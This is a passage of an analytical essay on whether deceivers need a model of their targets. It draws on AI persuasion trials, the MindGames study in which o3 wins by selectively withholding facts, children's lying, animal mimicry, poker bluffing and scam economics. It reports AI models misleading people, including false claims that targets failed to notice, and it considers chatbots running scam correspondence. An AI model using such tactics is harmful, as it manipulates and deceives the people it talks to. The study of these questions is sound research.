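Personalisation increased the change in opinion by an average of 0.43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of personalisation added more than 1 point. The average condition in the trial moved opinions by 9.4 points. Telling the language model to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions 2.29 points more than telling it to be as persuasive as possible, which is about five times the average gain from personalisation.

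But even a language model without personal data could read the participant's replies, and conversations lasted seven turns on average. The 0.43 points are what the data added to whatever the model could learn from the conversation. Conversations with GPT-4o were 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. Some of that advantage may come from adapting to the person, although a conversation also leaves room for more arguments. The newest models in the trial were GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, and current systems may make better use of personal data.

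Other studies have found larger effects. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites four experiments by Matz and colleagues, with 1,788 participants, in which personalised ChatGPT messages had significantly more influence than generic ones. It also cites a 900-person study by Salvi and colleagues, in which GPT-4 with personal data had 81.2% higher odds of persuading someone than a human without such data. That comparison changes both the persuader and the information, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to the data.

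*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) notes that other large studies found targeting added little to a strong generic prompt. The car example suggests why the quality of the generic message matters. Knowing his buyer raises the seller's success rate from that of his best single lie to 85%. If a third lie convinced 80% of all buyers, knowing who had inspected the car would add only 5 points.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tested what happens when a message relies on wrong information about its reader. In each of two experiments, about 650 Americans read short charity appeals and divided a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Some appeals were generic, some addressed people of the participant's own age group, gender, politics and religiosity, and some addressed people with the opposite profile. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning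 man might read an appeal addressed to young, left-leaning women with no religion.

Accurate personalisation didn't significantly increase donations in the first experiment. In the second, participants gave 13.7% of their bonus after an appeal personalised to them, 11.1% after a generic one and 11.0% after one written for the opposite kind of person. On a persuasiveness scale from 1 to 7, they rated the AI-written appeals 4.93 with the right profile, 4.94 with none and 4.55 with the wrong one. Compared with having no profile, a correct one raised donations but not ratings, while a wrong one lowered ratings but hardly changed donations. All these differences were small, as were the sums at stake.

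How much the AI says seems to matter more. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders, including champion debaters, but didn't test personalisation. The AI systems beat the debaters by 4.6 points, with replies averaging 294 words against the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited an AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and the AI did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

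Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell why making more claims is more persuasive. One possibility they mention is that a longer list is more likely to include the argument that a particular person finds convincing. If so, the AI doesn't need to predict which argument will work, just as the hiding robot wouldn't need to predict which clue would work if it used all three at once.

### Where persuasion differs from deception

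These trials measured changes in opinion about policies, which an honest persuader can bring about with true statements. In the 2025 trial, an automated check rated 81% of the AI systems' claims as accurate. The personal data also consisted mainly of attitudes and demographics, and didn't cover what the participant had seen or could easily check, which is what the car seller needs to know. Such information might add much more than 0.43 points if the AI had to convince people of a particular falsehood and some of them had evidence against it.

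In a 2025 trial, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a language model was no more persuasive when told to use made-up information than when told to use facts. This was a weak test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 points. In the 2026 trial, people who had heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied or made things up (correlation 0.05). Most people apparently failed to notice the false claims, without the AI having to work out who would believe them. That may be typical of claims the target can't check immediately. Mass scams, which send everyone the same message, rely on something similar.

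### Which mistakes are free

The car seller loses nothing by being wrong about a buyer's age, politics or reasons for wanting a car. He does need to judge correctly whether she has probably seen the damage, but his estimate of the probability that she has inspected the car can be far off, as long as it is on the same side of 58.3% as the true probability.

The serious mistakes in the other examples also concern the target's access to evidence or readiness to doubt. The hiding robot needs information about what the seeker can sense, the card-playing robot about whether the person is likely to challenge it, and the prosecutor about how much evidence the judge requires. *Sensed but Not Told* cites a study that fits this fairly well, in which the effect of deceptive AI arguments depended on how they related to what people already thought and on individual factors such as people's knowledge of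 the topic.

A mistake about the target can be harmless at first and matter later in the deception. Suppose the seller thinks a buyer hasn't looked under the car because she trusts him, but the real reason is that her back hurts. His mistake makes no difference to his first lie. But if she then says that her brother is coming later, the seller may stick to "no damage" because he believes she trusts him. If he knew about her back, he would expect the brother to look underneath and might switch to the repair story in time. The longer a deception lasts and the more the target can do to check it, the more the deceiver has to get right. For a single lie to a stranger, one correct guess may be enough, and often the deceiver doesn't need even that.

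## Does skill at reading beliefs go with skill at deceiving?

If deceivers rely on a model of what their targets believe, anyone who gets better at working out beliefs should also get better at deceiving, or at least do it more often. Psychologists have tested this on children, who are still learning to do both. More recently, researchers have compared humans and language models in a game where players must find out what someone believes before they can mislead him.

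### Teaching children about beliefs

The most direct test is to teach theory of mind to children who don't yet lie. Xiao Pan Ding and colleagues did this with three-year-olds in *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (2015). The Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie* describes the procedure. A child hid a candy under one of two cups while the experimenter's eyes were closed. The experimenter then asked where it was and chose whichever cup the child pointed to, so the child could win the candy only by pointing to the empty cup. Children who won ten candies could keep their favourite sticker.

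The researchers selected 42 children who had told the truth all ten times and randomly assigned them to one of two kinds of training, with six sessions on alternate days. One group learned about beliefs. For example, a child would discover that a pencil box didn't contain pencils, then work out what someone else would expect to find in it. The other group did exercises about quantities. When the children played the game again, those who had learned about beliefs lied more than the others, and the difference lasted for over a month.

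Because the assignment was random, this is good evidence that learning about beliefs can lead a child to start lying. It is weaker evidence about skill, because the experimenter always chose the cup the child pointed to, so every lie worked. A child who had only learned the rule "point to the empty cup" would have won as often as one who understood the experimenter perfectly.

Some of the other children may have found that rule for themselves. *Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) notes that both groups lied increasingly often over six more days of play, though the trained group continued to lie more. Losing a candy every time they told the truth could have taught the untrained children to lie without any lessons about beliefs.

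Gao and colleagues did a similar experiment with 66 Chinese children aged nine and ten. Each child received a disappointing gift, such as a garbage bag or a piece of crumpled paper, from an adult who claimed to have chosen it personally. None of the children pretended to like the gift. For the next four weeks, about half of them had a weekly session discussing stories about characters' beliefs and intentions, while the others discussed stories about physical events.

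Two weeks after the last session, each child received another bad gift. The researchers gave one point for claiming to like it and another for plausibly answering questions such as what they liked about it. The children who had discussed beliefs scored an average of 0.81 out of 2, and the others scored 0.21. Six months later, the trained group averaged 0.38 and the others 0.44, and the trained group had also lost its advantage in theory of mind. We would expect both effects to disappear together if the lying depended on theory of mind. But across all 66 children, improvement in theory of mind explained only 6.4% of the variation in lying after the training.

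The stories may have taught the children about lying as well as about beliefs, because the trained children spent some of their sessions discussing people who say false things to get what they want. In one story, a girl wants a turn on a swing, so she invents a message from home for the friend who won't get off it. In another, a rich beggar claims to be too poor to buy food. Gao and colleagues left out a story about a white lie because it was too similar to the gift task, but kept these two.

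### How strong is the link?

*Lying and Theory of Mind* (Lee and Imuta, 2021) combined 81 studies of 7,826 children aged 2 to 14. It found a correlation of 0.23 between lying and theory of mind, which means that differences in one account for about 5% of the differences in the other. If both follow a bell curve, a child above the median in theory of mind has about a 57% chance of also being above the median in lying, compared with 50% if there were no link.

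This correlation could understate how much a liar needs theory of mind. Lee and Imuta included studies of whether children understand lies, tell them and keep them up, none of which is quite the same as fooling someone. Also, a child who understands other people very well may choose to be honest.

The result also depends on which part of theory of mind researchers measure. In *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021) tested 97 Chinese children three times, about four months apart, starting when they were nearly four. Understanding that people can want different things predicted how the children's lying developed, as did understanding that what people know depends on what they have had access to. Understanding false beliefs did not predict it, which is some evidence against the idea that a liar has to represent the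 false belief he is trying to create. The findings fit better with the examples of the car seller and the hiding robot, who mainly needed to know what evidence the target had or could get.

Zhao and colleagues also found that lying predicted children's later understanding of how beliefs affect emotions. So the influence may run both ways, with children learning about other minds partly by trying to fool them.

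There is also some evidence that people can deceive an opponent without being able to predict him. *Deceptive behaviour in autism*, a review, describes a study in which six of 14 autistic adolescents and adults (43%) passed a deception task, but only about two of those six (33%) could say where their opponent would look for the object. The sample is tiny, and some participants may have had trouble with the question rather than the prediction. In another study in the same review, theory-of-mind training improved how well autistic children and adolescents deceived others in a game.

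### A game of selective disclosure

Early tests of whether language models can deceive resembled the written version of the Sally and Anne story. In tests published in 2024, Thilo Hagendorff gave language models short scenarios and had them choose what to tell someone, such as a burglar looking for something valuable. GPT-4 nearly always chose the misleading answer in simple scenarios, but less often when the other person expected to be deceived.

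Such results are hard to interpret, because a language model may have been trained on many similar stories. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* that even a person can pass the Sally and Anne test by using the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. They also cite work showing that language models gave inconsistent answers to slightly modified versions of such tests. They therefore used a game, MindGames, in which the player has to influence somebody over several turns of conversation.

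A persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals. In one scenario, the proposals concern AI policy, and each may affect safety, the speed of development and public trust. This makes nine facts. The persuader knows all of them and the target knows five.

Suppose the persuader wants the target to choose A, but the target currently prefers C. The target would switch to A if it learned that A speeds up development, which it likes, and that C makes AI less safe, which it dislikes. But if it also learned that B speeds up development and increases public trust, it would choose B. The persuader therefore has to disclose the first two facts and withhold the two about B. Every game has this structure, so a persuader who tells the target everything will lose.

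Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) introduced the game in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* and did not allow persuaders to say anything false. Winning the game is still fairly close to deception, because the target wrongly concludes from a selection of true facts that A suits it best.

In the REVEALED condition, the persuader can see what the target knows and values. In the HIDDEN condition, the persuader has to ask or infer. The 2026 study compared human persuaders with o3, a language model from OpenAI that reasons at length before answering, using three kinds of target:

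- a program that always chooses the best proposal for its assigned values, given what it knows. It believes whatever the persuader tells it and answers questions truthfully, but never volunteers anything;
- people who role-played assigned values and earned money for choosing the best proposal according to those values;
- people who acted on their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey.

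The persuaders succeeded in the following shares of games:

| Target | o3, HIDDEN | o3, REVEALED | Humans, HIDDEN | Humans, REVEALED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 6% | 65% | 29% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | 51% | 66% | 34% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 94% | 37% | 54% |

Moore and colleagues compare these results with a persuader who picks facts at random. If he makes *n* picks and may pick the same fact twice, he persuades the program with probability

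(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

Here (7/9)ⁿ is the chance that he picks neither of the two facts he needs to keep quiet. The part in brackets is the chance that he picks both facts he needs to disclose, given that he has avoided the other two. His chance of doing both is highest with six picks, at 7.5%.

In HIDDEN games against the program, o3 made an average of 5.3 disclosures. Five random picks would win 7.4% of games, so o3's 6% win rate is about what it would have got by choosing facts at random. People averaged 2.5 disclosures and won 29% of games. Two or three random picks would win at most 5%, so people must have chosen their facts far better than chance. They also asked more questions about what the target knew and valued, 6.1 per game to o3's 4.7. Individual results varied widely, though, and a minority of people won every game they played.

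### Persuading people without asking them anything

Against people with assigned values, o3 asked hardly any questions in the HIDDEN condition (0.4 per game) but persuaded them 51% of the time. Moore and colleagues conclude that a system can persuade people without "planning theory of mind", the ability to use an understanding of how beliefs and desires cause behaviour to plan what to say. They think people have this understanding, while o3 relies on learned associations between situations and persuasive strategies.

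To see how far the choice of facts explained o3's success, the researchers calculated what the program would have chosen after the same disclosures that human targets received. In the HIDDEN condition, o3's messages to people with assigned values would have persuaded the program in only 2% of games. The same was true of the human persuaders, who succeeded with 34% of real people. So both persuaded people mostly by means that wouldn't have worked on the program.

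One reason is that when two proposals looked equally good, the program always kept its original choice, while people may have been willing to pick the one the persuader wanted. Rhetoric may be another reason. In one conversation, o3 seems to have tried to change what the target valued by arguing that tight safety controls often hide problems. People also volunteered information about what they knew and wanted, but this can't be the whole explanation, because a persuader who used that information to choose better facts would have persuaded the program too.

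It is less clear that persuaders *deceived* the people they persuaded. According to Moore and colleagues, people with assigned values never made a worse choice than the program would have made, and in 19% of games they made a better one. Some games included a proposal that was better for both the persuader and the target than the target's first choice, and a target who agrees to such a proposal hasn't been deceived in any ordinary sense. But targets with assigned values earned a dollar whenever they chose the best proposal, and their average bonus was nine cents, so few of them can have chosen it.

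This makes the experiments with people weaker evidence about deception than about persuasion. The program is an unusual target, but it can't be charmed, and the persuader succeeds only if it ends up with a mistaken view of its options. When o3 had to find out about the program for itself, it did badly.

### Why did o3 fail?

When the researchers gave o3 the program's beliefs and values, its success rate rose from 6% to 65%. People with the same information succeeded 22% of the time. So o3 was good at predicting which facts would change the target's choice, but bad at finding out what it needed to make that prediction. People asked useful questions but did no better when given the answers, possibly because a player may have to track up to 17 pieces of information.

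The 2025 study suggests that o3's difficulty may have been quite narrow. Moore and colleagues tested o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, and found the same pattern. It won 78% of REVEALED games, but its success rate in HIDDEN games was not significantly above 10%. When they changed the HIDDEN game so that the model had to choose explicitly on each turn between asking a question and disclosing a fact, it won 80% of games. Giving it a description of a successful game instead raised its success rate to 60%, while hinting that it might want to ask about the target's preferences made little difference.

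Moore and colleagues played only 20 games with each of these variants, and they used o1-preview, not o3. But if the 80% is roughly right, o1-preview could question the target, build a picture of it and use that picture, and mostly failed to do so because it didn't ask. With the same change, the weaker models in the study asked many more questions but won no more games, so they apparently couldn't use the answers.

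The 2026 study lists other possible explanations for o3's failure. The model may have had trouble planning several steps ahead or keeping track of what information it had and lacked. It may also have been at a disadvantage because the program never volunteered anything, which breaks the normal rules of conversation. GPT-4o, which classified the persuaders' messages for the program, may have misclassified some of them. The study used the April 2025 version of o3, and newer models may be better at asking questions without being told to.

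The results with human targets are also less certain than they look in the table. The researchers excluded more than half of the games, mostly because the target's first choice didn't match their values. This left 35 to 62 games in each cell of the table's second row and 18 to 57 in each cell of the third. The 94% is 17 games out of 18. o3's improvement from HIDDEN to REVEALED wasn't significant with assigned values, and with people's own values it is no longer significant if fewer games are excluded. However, o3's lead over human persuaders in the REVEALED condition is significant with both kinds of human target.

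The clearest benefit of knowing the target is therefore the 59-point gain against the program. In the largest trial of AI persuasion, personal data added less than half a percentage point. The two results are compatible because an AI arguing about politics usually loses little by adding an argument that doesn't interest its listener. But in MindGames, one unnecessary fact can make the target choose B, and the car seller's repair story carries a similar risk.

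### Modelling someone who models you

The three-year-olds in the candy game had a trusting opponent. With a suspicious one, a child would also have to think about what the opponent thought of him. Researchers study this kind of reasoning in simulations where, as in the Werewolf game, agents differ in how deeply they model each other.

Suppose the opponent in the candy game thinks there are two kinds of children. Honest ones point to the correct cup 90% of the time, and liars point to the wrong cup 90% of the time. At first, the opponent considers both kinds equally likely. The first two rounds are worth one candy each, and the third is worth ten.

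A child who can reproduce this reasoning should tell the truth in the first two rounds. Each true answer multiplies the opponent's odds that he is honest by nine, so they reach 81 to 1. In the third round he points to the wrong cup, the opponent believes him, and he wins ten candies after giving up at most two. Even when the opponent discovers the lie, the odds fall only to 9 to 1, so the opponent will probably believe another lie.

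The opponent can't anticipate this plan because it hasn't considered that a child might tell the truth in order to be believed later. An opponent who reasoned one level deeper would expect the lie in the third round and choose the cup the child didn't point to. Against that opponent, the child should point to the correct cup.

But deeper reasoning isn't always better. If the child expects the deeper opponent but meets the trusting one, he points to the right cup and gives away ten candies. He would have done better with a simpler, correct model. He needs to know how deeply *this* opponent reasons and go one step further.

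*Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy* proposes a defence for agents who can't reason as deeply as their opponents. Such an agent can check whether its opponent's behaviour fits any type it knows about, and threaten to retaliate if it doesn't. In the candy game, two true answers followed by two lies would look odd coming from either an honest child or a liar. The opponent could stop trusting the child at that point without working out his plan.

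Programmers usually give the deeper agent in such simulations a correct model of the other agent, as they did for Donald the car dealer. A child playing against a stranger would have to guess whether she was trusting, and with ten candies at stake, he might have only one chance to find out.

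## What can deceive without modelling beliefs at all?

Many animals, programs and swindlers mislead strangers without guessing anything about them, whereas a child who plays the candy game against a stranger has to guess how suspicious the stranger is. Their signals still have to suit their targets, but instead of a belief model they can rely on natural selection, feedback from the target, the mathematics of a game, or a way of reaching only people who are easy to fool.

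In 1986 the psychologist Robert Mitchell distinguished four levels of animal deception:

1. The animal deceives because of how its body is built. Some butterflies have markings that look like a head at the wrong end, so predators attack the wrong part.
2. The animal performs an inborn act when it detects another animal. Some lizards play dead near a predator.
3. The animal learns a misleading act by trial and error. A mockingbird may feign an injury, which draws a predator away from its young.
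4. The animal recognises what another animal believes and acts on that. A chimpanzee that misleads others about the location of food may be doing this.

Only the fourth level requires theory of mind, and biologists disagree about whether any animal except humans reaches it.

### Lures that evolved

A male firefly of the genus *Photinus* flashes as he flies at night. If a female of his species glows in reply, he flies towards her. Predatory females of another genus, *Photuris*, give similar replies, and when a male comes within about five centimetres, they try to catch and eat him.

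To lure a male, a *Photuris* female only has to respond to flashes. Her glow suits the male because, over many generations, females whose glows attracted more males ate better and left more offspring. Glows that didn't work died out without any firefly working out why. Maquitico, Coronado and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive Seduction by Femme Fatale Fireflies and Its Avoidance by Males*, point out that the lure only has to copy the features the male uses to judge a signal. Other differences don't hurt the predator, just as being wrong about a buyer's politics doesn't hurt the car seller.

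Maquitico and colleagues watched *Photuris* females in a Mexican forest. In 83 of 92 observations, a female exchanged signals with at least one *Photinus* male, but only 9 observations ended in a catch. They didn't mark the females, so they probably watched some of them more than once. Males often hovered within a metre for several minutes, exchanging signals without coming closer, whereas they approach females of their own species directly. Some *Photuris* females attacked up to six times in a night, yet all nine catches came on the first attack. Nine catches are too few to prove much, but nothing here suggests that a female learns from her failures during the night.

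The main weakness of an evolved lure is that selection can improve it only over generations. If males become more cautious, each female still has to hunt with the responses she inherited. The lure may also fail with a slightly different target. Males of another species, *Photinus extensus*, live in the same forest, but in three mating seasons the researchers never saw one fly towards a *Photuris* female.

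An evolved lure can still work on an unfamiliar target if the target has the feature that the lure exploits. *Versatile Aggressive Mimicry of Cicadas by an Australian Predatory Katydid* (Marshall and Hill, 2009) describes an insect that attracts male cicadas by imitating the wing clicks with which receptive females answer the males' songs. It can attract males of many species it has never encountered. Marshall and Hill propose that it exploits features common to the duets of many singing insects. An evolved lure therefore fails when the target lacks the feature it exploits, or loses that feature faster than selection can adjust the lure.

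### Trying signals until one works

*Portia* is a genus of jumping spiders that prefer to eat other spiders and often hunt them on their own webs. Most web-building spiders see poorly and rely on the movement and tension of the silk, which Wilcox and Jackson (2002) compare to a language. *Portia* can move the silk with almost any combination of its eight legs and two palps (short limbs near the mouth). If the resident spider mistakes the movement for that of a trapped insect, it may come close enough for *Portia* to attack.

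*Portia* has ready-made signals for some kinds of prey. For others, as Jackson and Wilcox (1993) found in *Spider Flexibly Chooses Aggressive Mimicry Signals for Different Prey*, it starts with a wide range of signals and narrows them down according to how the resident spider responds. It repeats a signal that works, and starts varying its signals again if that one stops working. In the laboratory it has used this method to catch spiders it would never meet in nature.

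The rule "repeat what worked and change what didn't" requires no information about the target's beliefs, or even a target that has beliefs. *Arthropod Intelligence?* (Cross, Carvell and colleagues, 2020) describes experiments in which researchers put spiders on an island in a tray of water. A spider could try to leave by leaping or by swimming. The researchers chose one method at random to succeed, and made waves that carried the spider forward if it used that method and back to the island if it didn't. Seven species that find deceptive web signals by trial and error tended to repeat a method that worked and switch after one that failed. Two related species that aren't known to use such signals showed no sign of doing this.

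In another experiment, spiders looked at two displays from the top of a tower, one containing prey and the other dead leaves. Once a spider had started to climb down, the researchers removed both displays, so it had to choose between two walkways from memory. Of 266 spiders, 251 took the walkway that had led to the prey. Cross and colleagues conclude that *Portia* can plan using an internal representation of its surroundings. It might therefore represent something about the resident spider too. The evidence on web signals shows only that its trial-and-error method would work without such a representation.

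The method depends on surviving the failures, which is a serious matter for *Portia*, since its prey may eat it. Suppose that one of ten signals attracts a certain spider, and that *Portia* tries them in random order without repeating any that failed. If each wrong signal has a 5% chance of provoking a fatal attack, *Portia* lives to find the right one with probability

(1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95⁹) / 10 ≈ 0.80.

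If the chance of an attack is 30%, this falls to 0.32, and a deceiver that gets only one try succeeds one time in ten. The teenager gets roughly one try, because his parents would remember the first story when they heard the second. By contrast, a chatbot trained on users' ratings can fail with some users and do better with others.

### Bluffing by arithmetic

In some games, a player can work out, before meeting an opponent, how often to bluff. In 1950 the mathematician Harold Kuhn described a version of poker small enough to solve by hand. The deck is a jack, a queen and a king. Two players, Nora and Tom, each put one chip in the pot and receive one card. Nora acts first and can bet one more chip or check, which means passing. If she bets, Tom must either call, by matching her chip, or fold and lose the pot. If she checks, Tom can check too or bet a chip. If he bets, Nora must then call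 or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

Suppose Nora has the jack. If she checks, she will lose her first chip, because either card Tom might have beats hers. If she bets, Tom will call with the king, but with the queen he can't tell whether she has the jack or the king.

Let *p* be the chance that Nora has the jack when she bets and Tom has the queen. Folding costs Tom one chip. Calling wins him two chips if she has the jack and loses him two if she has the king, so on average it brings him

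2*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 2.

This equals −1, the result of folding, when *p* is 1/4. If Nora bluffs less than this, Tom should always fold his queens, and if she bluffs more, he should always call with them. To give him nothing to exploit, she should bet with three kings for every jack. Even if she bets with every king, she can bluff with at most a third of her jacks. In equilibrium, she bets the jack with probability α, between 0 and 1/3, and the king with probability 3α. She always checks the queen, and if Tom then bets, she calls with probability α + 1/3.

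Nora gets all these numbers from the rules and the size of the bets. If she chooses α = 1/3, she can roll a die whenever she has the jack and bluff on a one or a two. Whether Tom is a nervous beginner or a professional, and even if he knows exactly what she is doing, she loses on average at most 1/18 of a chip per hand, a disadvantage that comes from having to act first. When he folds a queen to her jack, he makes a mistake he would have avoided if he had seen her card, so the bluff is deception in the functional sense.

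However, this strategy does not adjust to Tom's weaknesses. Suppose he always folds the queen when Nora bets but otherwise plays correctly. Her bluffs now succeed more often, but her kings earn less because he never calls with a queen. These effects cancel out, so she still loses 1/18 of a chip per hand. If she noticed his habit, she could bluff with every jack and check every king, which would win her 1/9 of a chip per hand. Knowing this fact about Tom is therefore worth 1/6 of a chip per hand.

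The method also needs a game with known rules that somebody can solve, at least approximately. Programs have extended it to much larger games. Pluribus, a poker program from 2019, beat professionals at six-player Texas hold'em over 10,000 hands. It learned mostly by playing against copies of itself, and it worked out how it would play every hand it might hold, so that its bets wouldn't reveal which one it had. It did not adapt to individual opponents' habits. Nora's strategy limits her average loss whatever Tom does, but an equilibrium strategy gives no such guarantee in a six-player game. Pluribus's result was therefore evidence that the approach can work without that guarantee.

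In 2022 the AI company DeepMind presented DeepNash, which plays Stratego, a board game in which each player hides the ranks of 40 pieces from the other. DeepNash learned by playing against itself, using a method designed to approach an equilibrium, and it didn't simulate future moves during a game. In one game against a human expert, it chased a strong piece with a weak one, as if the weak piece were its strongest. The opponent sent out his spy, the only piece that can defeat the strongest piece by attacking it, and lost the spy. DeepNash's designers gave it no separate part for modelling an opponent's beliefs, though its neural network may have learned to represent something like them.

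### Letting the gullible identify themselves

A deceiver who can't tell which people are gullible can get them to come forward. Many scam emails offer the reader a share of a stolen fortune in Nigeria, although this trick is so well known that the country's name alone makes people suspicious. On one website that collects such emails, 51% mention Nigeria and another 34% mention a different West African country. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) argues that the implausible story benefits the scammer because hardly anyone replies except the people most likely to pay.

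Sending the emails costs almost nothing, but corresponding with everyone who replies takes a lot of work. If a victim who pays brings in a net gain *G* and a correspondence that leads nowhere costs *C*, answering all the replies is profitable only if the share of people replying who will eventually pay is greater than

*C* / (*G* + *C*).

Suppose *G* is $2,000 and *C* is $20, so that about 1% of those who reply must pay. The scammer writes to a million people, of whom 100 could be talked into paying. The following invented figures compare two letters:

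| | Replies from people who will pay | Replies from others | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible letter | 90 | 20,000 | −$220,000 |
| Implausible letter | 50 | 500 | $90,000 |

The implausible letter loses almost half of the victims, but it screens out nearly everyone who would have wasted the scammer's time. He doesn't need to know anything about individual readers, because they sort themselves by deciding whether to reply.

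Herley's argument is an economic model, and he didn't ask any scammers why they write as they do. They may have just kept using a letter that made money. The letter is also only part of the scam. Herley notes that the scam requires skill in manipulation, and a scammer who spends weeks persuading someone to send money probably learns a good deal about what that person believes.

The filter loses its purpose if correspondence is free. With *C* at zero, the plausible letter in the table would earn $180,000 and the implausible one $100,000, so a scammer who could leave the correspondence to a cheap chatbot would do better with the plausible letter. People who have no intention of paying can also exploit the filter by pretending to be gullible. Herley suggests flooding scammers with such replies, and in this example 4,500 of them would wipe out the profit. The method is also useless to anyone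 who has to deceive a particular person, such as the teenager, who needs his own parents to believe his story.

### Do apes read beliefs or behaviour?

Chimpanzees sometimes deceive each other in ways that look like Mitchell's fourth level. In one study, researchers hid some food and showed only one chimpanzee in a group, Belle, where it was. Another chimpanzee, Rock, kept taking it from her, so she began to sit on the food until he left. When he learned to push her aside, she waited at a distance until he looked elsewhere. Rock then started to look away or wander off, then suddenly turn and run at her as she uncovered the food.

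Belle and Rock may each have worked out what the other knew and intended. But Belle could also have learned that she loses food when Rock is facing her, and Rock could have learned that food appears after he turns his back. Researchers call this behaviour-reading, since it uses only what an animal can observe.

Brian Hare and colleagues (2000) ran the best-known experiment in favour of mind-reading. A low-ranking chimpanzee competed with a dominant one for two pieces of food. Both animals could see one piece, while a barrier hid the other from the dominant animal. The low-ranking chimpanzee preferred the hidden piece, and the researchers concluded that chimpanzees know what others can and can't see. The car seller and the hiding robot needed the same kind of knowledge, about what their target had access to. The experiment does not show that chimpanzees understand false beliefs.

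Sceptics such as Daniel Povinelli reply that the chimpanzee may have learned to avoid food that a dominant animal is facing with nothing in between. They favour a test that such a rule can't solve. A chimpanzee first tries on two visors of different colours, one transparent and the other opaque. It then begs for food from one of two people, each wearing one of the visors. The chimpanzee has never begged from anyone in a visor, so it can choose the right person only by applying its own experience to them. Chimpanzees that had grown up in close contact with people showed no evidence of being able to do this.

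Later experiments have given the other side better evidence. In 2016 Christopher Krupenye and colleagues showed apes films in which a person didn't see somebody remove an object from its hiding place. Eye-tracking showed that the apes tended to look towards the place where the person would wrongly search. As with the Sally and Anne test, a simple rule about where people last saw something would explain this too. In 2019 Fumihiro Kano and colleagues combined the films with the idea behind the visors. Some apes had learned from their own experience that a barrier was opaque, and others that a similar-looking barrier was see-through. They then watched a person stand behind the barrier while somebody moved the object. Only the apes with experience of the opaque barrier expected the person to make a mistake, which is difficult to explain by a rule about visible behaviour. But the apes only had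 to anticipate an action, so the experiment doesn't show that they use the same ability when they deceive.

The dispute extends to western scrub jays, which hide food and steal from each other's stores. In one experiment, jays that had stolen food moved their own after another bird had watched them hide it, while jays that had never stolen did not. Some researchers think that the thieves attributed their own intentions to the watching bird. However, Elske van der Vaart and colleagues built a simulated bird that has no theory of mind and moves its food more often when it is under stress. The simulation reproduced much of the behaviour reported in jays.

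*Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* raises a similar problem about *Portia*, which waits until a larger spider is wrapping an insect before it crosses the web to attack. *Portia* may represent the other spider as distracted, or it may only respond to the wrapping. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in familiar situations, so even a long record of successful deception there can't show which is correct.

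### Does information about a typical target count?

Someone who thinks every deceiver needs a model of its target can reply that these deceivers have a model of the typical target, though not of the individual. The glow of a *Photuris* female contains information about what attracts *Photinus* males, so a biologist who had never seen a male could learn something about males by studying it. The scam letter reflects the fact that gullible people are rare and most others recognise the story.

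The reply is correct if a target model includes any information about how targets react. A signal that regularly misleads its targets must fit them in some way, and whatever makes it fit carries information about them. But this follows almost directly from the word "regularly", and it applies equally to a butterfly's wing or a plastic fishing lure in a drawer. We wouldn't expect to learn what a particular fish believes by examining the lure.

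It also fits some cases badly. Nora's strategy doesn't describe a typical opponent, because she worked it out without any information about how people play. At most, it assumes that Tom would rather win chips than lose them, so nobody could learn from it whether he folds his queens. Once *Portia* has found a signal that works, it does have information about the individual spider in front of it, but only because it has already tried the signal on that spider.

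People who hope to read an AI system's picture of its user need the system to hold information about that particular user, preferably information that would predict how the user will react to a message nobody has tried. The reply defends the claim that deceivers need models by counting information about typical targets as a model. Defended this way, the claim no longer implies that a deceptive system holds the information these people need.

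The defender could instead limit the claim to deceivers that can fool an unfamiliar person on the first attempt, outside any game they have solved, with a message made for the occasion. None of the four substitutes would be enough for this on its own, and the teenager does it when he first uses the library story. But a deceiver may be able to avoid such situations. If it has many targets, loses little when it fails and quickly learns what worked, it can do a lot of damage without being able to predict any one target.

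## Can it be proved that a capable deceiver contains a model of its target?

Fireflies and scam letters show that some deceivers can deceive without modelling anyone's beliefs, but it would take a proof to settle whether a more capable deceiver could do the same. The closest results are theorems about control and planning in general, so applying them to deception requires an inference.

### The good regulator theorem

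The title of the oldest of these theorems sounds like exactly what the argument needs. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, consider a regulator that responds to events in some system, where the two together determine an outcome. When a hunter shoots at a pheasant, for example, the regulator is his brain, the system is the bird and the gun, and the outcome is a hit or a miss. Regulation succeeds if it makes the outcome as regular as possible. Conant and Ashby measure this by the outcome's entropy,

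*H* = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*),

where *p*(*z*) is the probability of outcome *z*. Entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and it rises as the outcomes become more varied.

Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest of the best regulators always responds in the same way to the same state of the system. Suppose a regulator's responses to some state sometimes lead to one outcome and sometimes to another. It could lower the entropy of the outcomes by always producing whichever of the two is more common overall, so it isn't one of the best. One of the best regulators might still alternate between responses that lead to the same outcome, but this adds complexity for no benefit, so the simplest one doesn't. They call such a regulator a model of the system because the system's state determines its response.

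By this standard, a teenager who says "library" no matter who asks or what mood they are in is a model of his parents. He would be one even if they never believed him, because always getting caught is a regular outcome.

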